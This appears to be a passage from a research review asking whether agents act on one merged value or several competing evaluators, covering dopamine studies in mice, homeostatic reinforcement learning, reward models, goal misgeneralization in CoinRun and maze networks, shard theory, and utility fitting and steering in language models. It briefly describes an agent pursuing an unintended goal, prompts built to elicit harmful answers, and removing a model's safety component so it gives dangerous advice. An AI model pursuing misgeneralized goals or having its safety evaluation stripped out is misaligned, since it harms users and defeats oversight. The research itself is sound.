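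Signals that predict food and water are less specialized. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate one tone with food and another with water. Of the dopamine neurons recorded, 72 percent responded to both tones in hungry mice and 62 percent did in thirsty mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. On this evidence alone, a common currency would seem the obvious explanation.

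The researchers then made well-fed mice hungry by activating their AgRP neurons with a drug. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1 standard deviations above baseline. The response to the water tone went from 1.9 to 1.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so hunger changed one input to a largely shared signal. Mamaligas and colleagues argue that the change must happen before the signal reaches the dopamine cells' bodies, because making those cells more excitable would have strengthened their responses to both tones.

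This result counts against one way of merging needs, but not against merging them in general. Suppose a mouse is 1 unit short of water. With n = 4 and m = 2, the merged agent values a unit of water at 1 if it has eaten enough, but at only 0.06 if it is also 3 units short of food. If the mice worked this way, their response to the water tone should have almost disappeared when they became hungry. It did not, although a response to a tone is an imperfect measure of value, and these mice had little need of water to begin with. An agent that minimized the sum of its squared deficits would also merge its needs, but it would value the water at 1 in both cases.

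The separation may begin well before signals reach the dopamine neurons. Hamidi and Deacon cite *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, by Weber and colleagues (2025), for the view that several independent pathways carry reward signals from the body to the brain. Grove and colleagues traced part of such a pathway for water. Silencing a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus prevented the dopamine neurons from responding to water in the stomach. Stimulating thirst neurons in the subfornical organ strengthened the response but had little effect when no water arrived, so thirst adjusted the response to water. But a single evaluator also needs separate information about water and food before it can weigh them, so we would expect independent pathways into the brain whether the agent has one goal or many.

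### Simulated agents whose parts are known

In a living brain, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Simulated agents avoid this problem because the researchers decide how many evaluators to build. Many of the relevant simulations use *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the approach behind Keramati and Gutkin's merged agent, whose reward at each step is the drop in D. If we add up these rewards, discounting each by γ per step, we get

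D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting distance, D₀, so it can increase the total only by making the later distances smaller, and the earliest of these count most. The agent therefore tries to keep D low, whatever formula the designer chooses for it.

Dulberg and colleagues (2022) called the merged agent in their grid world monolithic and the summed agent, which had a separate network for each need, modular. Each resource was concentrated near its own corner of the grid, so an agent that stayed in one corner would meet one need while the other three slowly got worse. The agents could see only the squares around them and their own internal levels. Each agent's final stage produced one number for each of the four directions, and the agent usually moved in the direction with the highest number.

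The two agents differed more in their behavior than in their outputs. Both began by moving at random, and the researchers varied how long it took for random moves to fall to 1 percent of the total, from one step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better when this period was longer, while the modular agent did at least as well with one step as with longer periods.

The comparison favored the monolithic agent in one respect. Dulberg and colleagues tried a range of discount factors on that agent, found that 0.5 worked best, and used the same value for the modular agent without tuning it separately.

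The task was simpler than regulating a real body, though, because each resource affected only one internal level. Food and water are not so independent, as the salted food in Richman and colleagues' experiment shows. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes a model that accounts for correlations between drives. A body with interacting needs might be harder for separate modules to manage, since a module that satisfies one need could undo another module's work.

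### Two designs with two objectives

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two agents had different objectives. With n = 4 and m = 2, the monolithic agent minimized the square root of the sum of its deficits' fourth powers. Each module of the modular agent applied the same formula to a single deficit d, which gives √(d⁴) = d². The agent added its modules' values, so in effect it minimized the sum of the squared deficits. For deficits of 3 and 4, the monolithic agent's distance is √(81 + 256), or about 18.4, and the modular agent's is 9 + 16, or 25.

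The two formulas can rank the same states in opposite orders, so they differ in more than scale. Suppose only two needs are unmet.

| Deficits | Monolithic objective | Modular objective | Total deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 18.4 | 25 | 7 |
| 0 and 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 and 4 | 22.6 | 32 | 8 |

Lower numbers are better. The monolithic agent prefers two deficits of 4 to a single deficit of 5, because fourth powers give the largest deficit much more weight. The modular agent prefers the single deficit of 5. The last column matters because Dulberg and colleagues scored both agents by their average total deficit, and on that measure the modular agent's preference is the right one. Neither agent trained on the score itself, but squares are closer to it than fourth powers are.

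When the researchers fixed one level at 20 at step 15,000, only the monolithic agent lost control of its other levels. The difference in objectives might explain much of this. Under the monolithic agent's formula, the fixed deficit meant that improving the other levels added almost no reward, whereas with a sum of squares those improvements add as much as before.

The difference in rewards might even have contributed to the exploration result. At the start, all four levels were 4.5 below their set points. If the monolithic agent brought them to their set points one at a time while the others stayed constant, it would earn about 5.4 for the first, 6.4 for the second, 8.4 for the third and 20.25 for the last. The modular agent would earn 20.25 for each. An agent that earns so little for its first successes may well need more random exploration to learn what is good for it. Dulberg and colleagues'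 explanation, that modules with conflicting preferences move the agent to new places, could still be correct, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

A third difference is how the modules learned. They used Q-learning, so the modular agent's totals could be too high, as with the agent stuck between food and water. The low discount factor limits this error, because a reward ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth of its full value.

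*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) presents the contrast between the designs as one between global optimization and decentralized control. To test this, an experimenter could train one large network to reduce the sum of squared deficits and compare it with the four modules. If the large network coped just as well as the modules when one level was stuck, the fourth powers in the monolithic agent's formula caused the original failure. If it still lost control of the other levels, the modular structure would explain the difference. The experimenter has to change the large network's reward rather than the modules' rewards, because the monolithic agent's formula can't be split into a separate reward for each need.

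The same team's larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents again explored without being made to, coped better with changing environments and still did well as the number of needs grew. Its abstract describes the monolithic agents as using "a single aggregate measure of success," which would fit either formula, so it does not establish that the comparison controlled for the objective. That control matters most for the result about the number of needs. Under the fourth-power formula, fixing the first of four equal deficits of 4.5 gives a reward of 5.4, but fixing the first of sixteen gives 2.6. A monolithic agent with that objective would have more trouble as needs were added, even if having a single network were not itself a problem.

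The study's supporting analysis instead attributes the modular agents' advantage to their exploration and more efficient internal representations. That is plausible, since a module that handles only water can ignore most of what matters for food. Hamidi and Deacon cite both papers in support of separate objectives. The 2022 experiment alone can't support that conclusion, because the modular agent's objective also reduces to one number, the sum of its squared deficits.

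## Value signals in trained neural networks

Dulberg and colleagues knew how many evaluators their simulated agents had because they had built each one. Researchers don't know this about most trained networks, but they can read and change any number inside them, and they have studied three kinds of scalar value signal. The first is the score from a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgments to score another network's output. The second is a reinforcement learner's own estimate of the reward still to come. The third is a utility that researchers compute from the choices of a language model (the kind of network behind chatbots), or try to read from its *activations*, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. These signals differ in how much they affect behavior, and some hardly affect it.

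### Reward models and Borda count

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People pick the better of two answers, many times over, and a reward model learns to give answers scores that fit these choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, but the finished chatbot normally runs without the reward model.

The standard method assumes that each answer has a utility u, and that people choose answer a over answer b with probability

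1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a)))

When two answers have equal utility, each is equally likely to be chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73 percent chance. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the choice also depends on something the reward model can't see, such as who is judging, the model's scores rank the answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give any answer any score.

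Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of comparisons that each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks B first, although A would win a majority vote against either of the others. This happens because training adjusts the scores until each answer's total predicted wins match its total actual wins. The best-fitting scores here predict that A beats B 42 percent of the time and C 78 percent of the time. A actually beats each of them 60 percent of the time, which gives the same total. The scores alone look like an ordinary ranking, so a developer would need the original comparisons to notice the poor fit.

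The scores also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives this information a low score, even though it matters a great deal to the minority who need it. So the score is not, in general, a weighted sum of people's utilities like the one in Harsanyi's theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

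They did find a way to detect that something is missing. Their modified reward model estimates a range of utilities for each answer, from which they calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from the answers themselves. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were based on helpfulness and honesty and half on harmlessness. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the combined data have a hidden source of disagreement, but not how many standards there are, because random mistakes by a single judge would also lower r².

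The hidden disagreement affected which answers the reward models preferred. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52 percent of the time. The figure was 4 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 25 percent for one trained on both.

When a chatbot is trained to be both helpful and harmless, each of its answers gets a single score, and one person with unusual tastes could have given the same scores. Training on two standards therefore doesn't mean the chatbot has two goals. It might still develop separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness, but a researcher would have to look for them in the chatbot itself.

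### A value estimate that doesn't control the agent

If a reinforcement learner always takes the action with the highest Q-value, its value estimates drive its behavior by design. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimates are used only to train the actor, so the agent's behavior can differ from what those estimates would predict. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes a case from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent earned a reward only by reaching it.

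When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped there or come back. Each of the 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. Someone who recorded only the critic would think the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and someone who watched only its behavior would think its goal was to go right, though it had been rewarded for neither. This mismatch doesn't make the agent a coalition, because the critic doesn't influence its choices after training.

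### Editing a maze-solving network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of one network trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

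In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, and a prediction from three distances was right 82.4 percent. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. The network therefore seems more likely to go to the cheese when it is close in a straight line, whether or not the path to it is short.

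About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

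The researchers could also redirect the network by raising one of its 32,768 activations at that stage. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went toward the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation. Redirecting it was harder when the target was far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other cheese-finding circuits that the researchers had not identified.

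In another set of experiments, researchers subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the network's activations made it much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there, and making both edits together produced both effects. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner.

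Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Their edits changed its responses to the cheese and the corner separately, but separate control is the weakest of the criteria for a coalition. The 11 channels represent where the cheese is, not how much it is worth, so editing them would mislead an agent with one goal just as easily as an agent with several. Mini and colleagues also found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. An agent that scored every square with a single function of the square's distance from the cheese and the corner would respond to these edits in much the same way.

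A better test would stop the network from going to the cheese without removing its information about where the cheese is. For example, researchers could train a small extra network to predict the cheese's location from the later activations. If an edit stopped the original network from going to the cheese while these predictions stayed accurate, the edit would have changed how the network uses the location information rather than removing it.

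Later work has edited other parts of an agent's decision-making. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers changed how an agent represented future moves in box-pushing puzzles, and both its internal plan and its behavior changed. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a grid with two routes to the same destination, which lets researchers change an agent's preferred route without changing the task. Neither experiment would show how many goals an agent has, because changing a plan or a route is different from changing what the agent is trying to achieve.

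Such edits don't always work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that researchers could read information about the task from the activations of a language model moving around a grid. But they could not easily change its moves by replacing the activations in a single layer, perhaps because the information is spread across many layers.

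### Shard theory

The maze network fits *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). (Turner also supervised the maze study.) In their view, rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, rather than giving an agent one overall goal. These computations become "shards," each of which is active in situations like those in which it earned rewards before. The active shards then compete to influence the agent's action. In the maze, a cheese shard would be most active near cheese, while a corner shard would be active almost everywhere.

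A bid can be an amount that a shard adds to an action's score before the network turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the cheese shard adds 2 to the score for going left and the corner shard adds 1 to the score for going up. The odds then favor left by e^(2 − 1), or about 2.7 to 1. Without the cheese shard, the odds favor up by the same ratio. If bids add in this way, making two edits together should change the log odds by the sum of their separate effects. Mini and colleagues' combined edit gives some support for this, but a single function with one term for cheese and one for the corner would pass the same test.

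One objection to shard theory is that the shards may merge into one utility function. Their choices already amount to a single objective if they meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. If they don't, an agent that can plan still has a reason to settle its internal conflicts in advance, as Wentworth and Lorell argued about committees.

Shards seem more likely to merge in an agent that can reason about its own conflicts than in the maze network, which has no mechanism for bargaining between them. Training also put little pressure on the network to balance cheese against the corner consistently, because the two were always close together. Even if shards did merge in their effects on choices, they might still be separate inside the network, where an experimenter could remove one and leave the rest.

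### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a utility function in the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive $5,000" or the passing of a law, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B." The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, and then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a spread σ. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

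Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time when the combined spread in the denominator is 1, and 69 percent of the time when it is 2.

The fitted utilities predicted 92 percent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs not used in the fitting, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. The fit was generally better for more capable models, and preference cycles fell below 1 percent in the largest ones. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models have coherent value systems.

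A coalition with fixed weights would produce the same results as a single goal, because the weighted sum of its members' scores is itself a utility function. For example, one part of a model might score outcomes by their effect on people and another by their effect on the model itself, and the model might choose the outcome with the highest total when the first score counts twice as much as the second.

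The researchers also predicted the utilities from the models' activations with a *probe*, a simple formula they fitted to the activations. The probe did little better than chance in a model with 1 billion parameters, but almost as well as the fitted utilities in one with 70 billion. However, the value it found could equally be a coalition's total.

The spread σ can hide disagreement too. An outcome that scores well with one evaluator and badly with another would get a wide spread if the two took turns controlling the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same formula in one version of their method, but treated the spread as a sign of hidden context. Researchers could likewise check whether the outcomes with the widest spreads in a language model involve conflicting values. They would first need to rule out simpler causes of a wide spread, such as a tendency to choose whichever option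 comes first.

### How much depends on the question

The utilities also depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed to value the lives of people from some countries more than others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a scale with no neutral answer, and it again favored some countries. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

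Forcing a choice may have exposed a weak bias that the model does not usually show, or it may have created one. Other results from Khan and colleagues make it hard to treat any single format as the true measure. In survey questions on other subjects, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked five models to reply with a number instead of words. The models' answers often changed by more than people's answers typically differ between countries.

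Sensitivity to wording alone is not evidence of a coalition. A different, consistent ranking for each wording would be more suggestive, because the wording might then be selecting which evaluator is in control. Researchers could fit a separate utility function for each wording and check whether a few components explain all of them, as in a table of values for different need states.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences are coherent by making options better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. GPT-5.4's preference for an outcome rose or stayed level at every step in only 41 percent of these comparisons, or 59 percent when the model reasoned before answering. The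 smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 54 and 74 percent, so coherence did not simply increase with scale. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), however, studied models' choices between tasks and found that coherence increases with capability.

These results are compatible, because a utility function can predict most choices correctly and still get many small steps wrong. Ajayi and colleagues' test is also strict, since a single dip in the seven steps counts as a failure. A coalition of evaluators would not easily explain the dips, because an improvement that leaves everything else unchanged should raise at least one evaluator's score and lower none. The dips are more likely to come from noise or misreading than from competing goals.

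If a utility function describes what a model is trying to achieve, the model should work harder for outcomes with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models and predicted 94 percent of their held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

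The models' work for a preferred outcome beat their work for a less preferred one 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because their work won 77 percent of the time after an explicit appeal for more effort. Some consequences did affect their work. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work won only about 40 percent of the time against work with no such consequence. The fitted utilities therefore described how these models answered questions about outcomes but did not predict how well the models worked.

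### Steering a model's choices

Researchers can test whether a value signal inside a language model has any effect by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and found a direction in the activations that predicted these utilities. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, they added this direction to the activations on the text of one task and subtracted it on the text of the other. The chance that the model chose a given task was about 1 percent when they steered against it and about 99 percent when they steered toward it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

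The direction also worked when the model played a character with very different preferences. Normally, harmful responses scored 4.52 points lower along it than harmless ones. When the researchers told the model to play an evil character, harmful responses scored 1.15 points higher. Steering along it changed the model's choices under all six characters they tried, from about 5 percent to about 95 percent on average.

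The same scalar value signal can follow opposite standards in the same network, as we would expect if it were the output of a comparator. Raising the signal would then favor a task whichever standard was in use, much as an electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex can raise the value of juice without showing where that value came from. We could also say that the model has one goal, to act as its current character would. Gilg and colleagues argue against this reading partly because steering can make the model choose tasks that its character would reject, but strong enough steering might do that on either reading.

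In the other model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the direction predicted utilities even better than the one in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.87, but steering along it produced no comparable change in choices. Predictive accuracy alone therefore does not establish that a direction influences choices. Several unrelated directions also tracked preferences, so we can't count goals by counting such directions.

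The direction that best separates a model's possible choices may not be the best one for steering the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied a model that had to choose between conflicting instructions. Adding the best-separating direction only raised the paper's measure of successful steering from 0.132 to 0.156. Adding the average of four directions, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530.

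A value signal can also affect behavior without affecting which option a model picks. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B read conversations in which an assistant tried to guess a hidden rule. They compared its activations before and after the assistant satisfied the rule, and used the difference to define a "value axis." Moving the model's activations up this axis as it solved math problems made it less likely to stop and change its approach, and moving them down made it more likely to. But raising the value of one item in a list did not make the model pick that item more often. The axis seems to measure how well things are going, like the value of a state in reinforcement learning, rather than how good each option is.

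### Tests that a network makes possible

Experiments on networks avoid several problems that researchers face with brains. A mouse that has drunk a drop of water is no longer in the same state, but a researcher can give a network the same input again with only one activation changed. Gilg and colleagues repeated inputs with and without steering to show that the steering caused the change they observed. Researchers can also copy activations from one situation to another, as Mini and colleagues did, or set part of a network to zero without disturbing the rest.

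None of these studies completely removed one suspected evaluator and checked that the others still worked as before. To do that, researchers would have to find every part of the evaluator, which is difficult, as the maze network's unidentified cheese circuits show. Researchers also haven't tested whether the suspected evaluators in the maze network learn separately. They could train a copy of the network in mazes where cheese brings a penalty and see whether its attraction to the corner changes. No change would suggest that the evaluators learn separately, but a change would be harder to interpret because training could alter parts of the network that both attractions use.

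Even a successful edit doesn't show what the edited part represents. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't identify a model's beliefs, desires or intentions from its internals alone. In their example, a belief and an assumption adopted for practical purposes can both guide behavior and fit with a person's other views, so a probe might find either. To tell them apart, we have to see whether the person keeps the idea when the practical stakes change. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal measurements with demanding tests of behavior in many settings.

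This is a good reason not to call a direction a goal just because it predicts choices in one kind of question. Zhou and Ackerman's competition was a test of this sort, and their utilities failed it. Behavioral tests work best alongside internal measurements, because behavior alone would never reveal a coalition with fixed weights. For example, if one part of a language model evaluates safety and another evaluates helpfulness, removing the safety part should make the model more willing to give dangerous advice about medicines, electrical repairs and chemicals alike. The model should still understand the dangers and be just as helpful with harmless questions.
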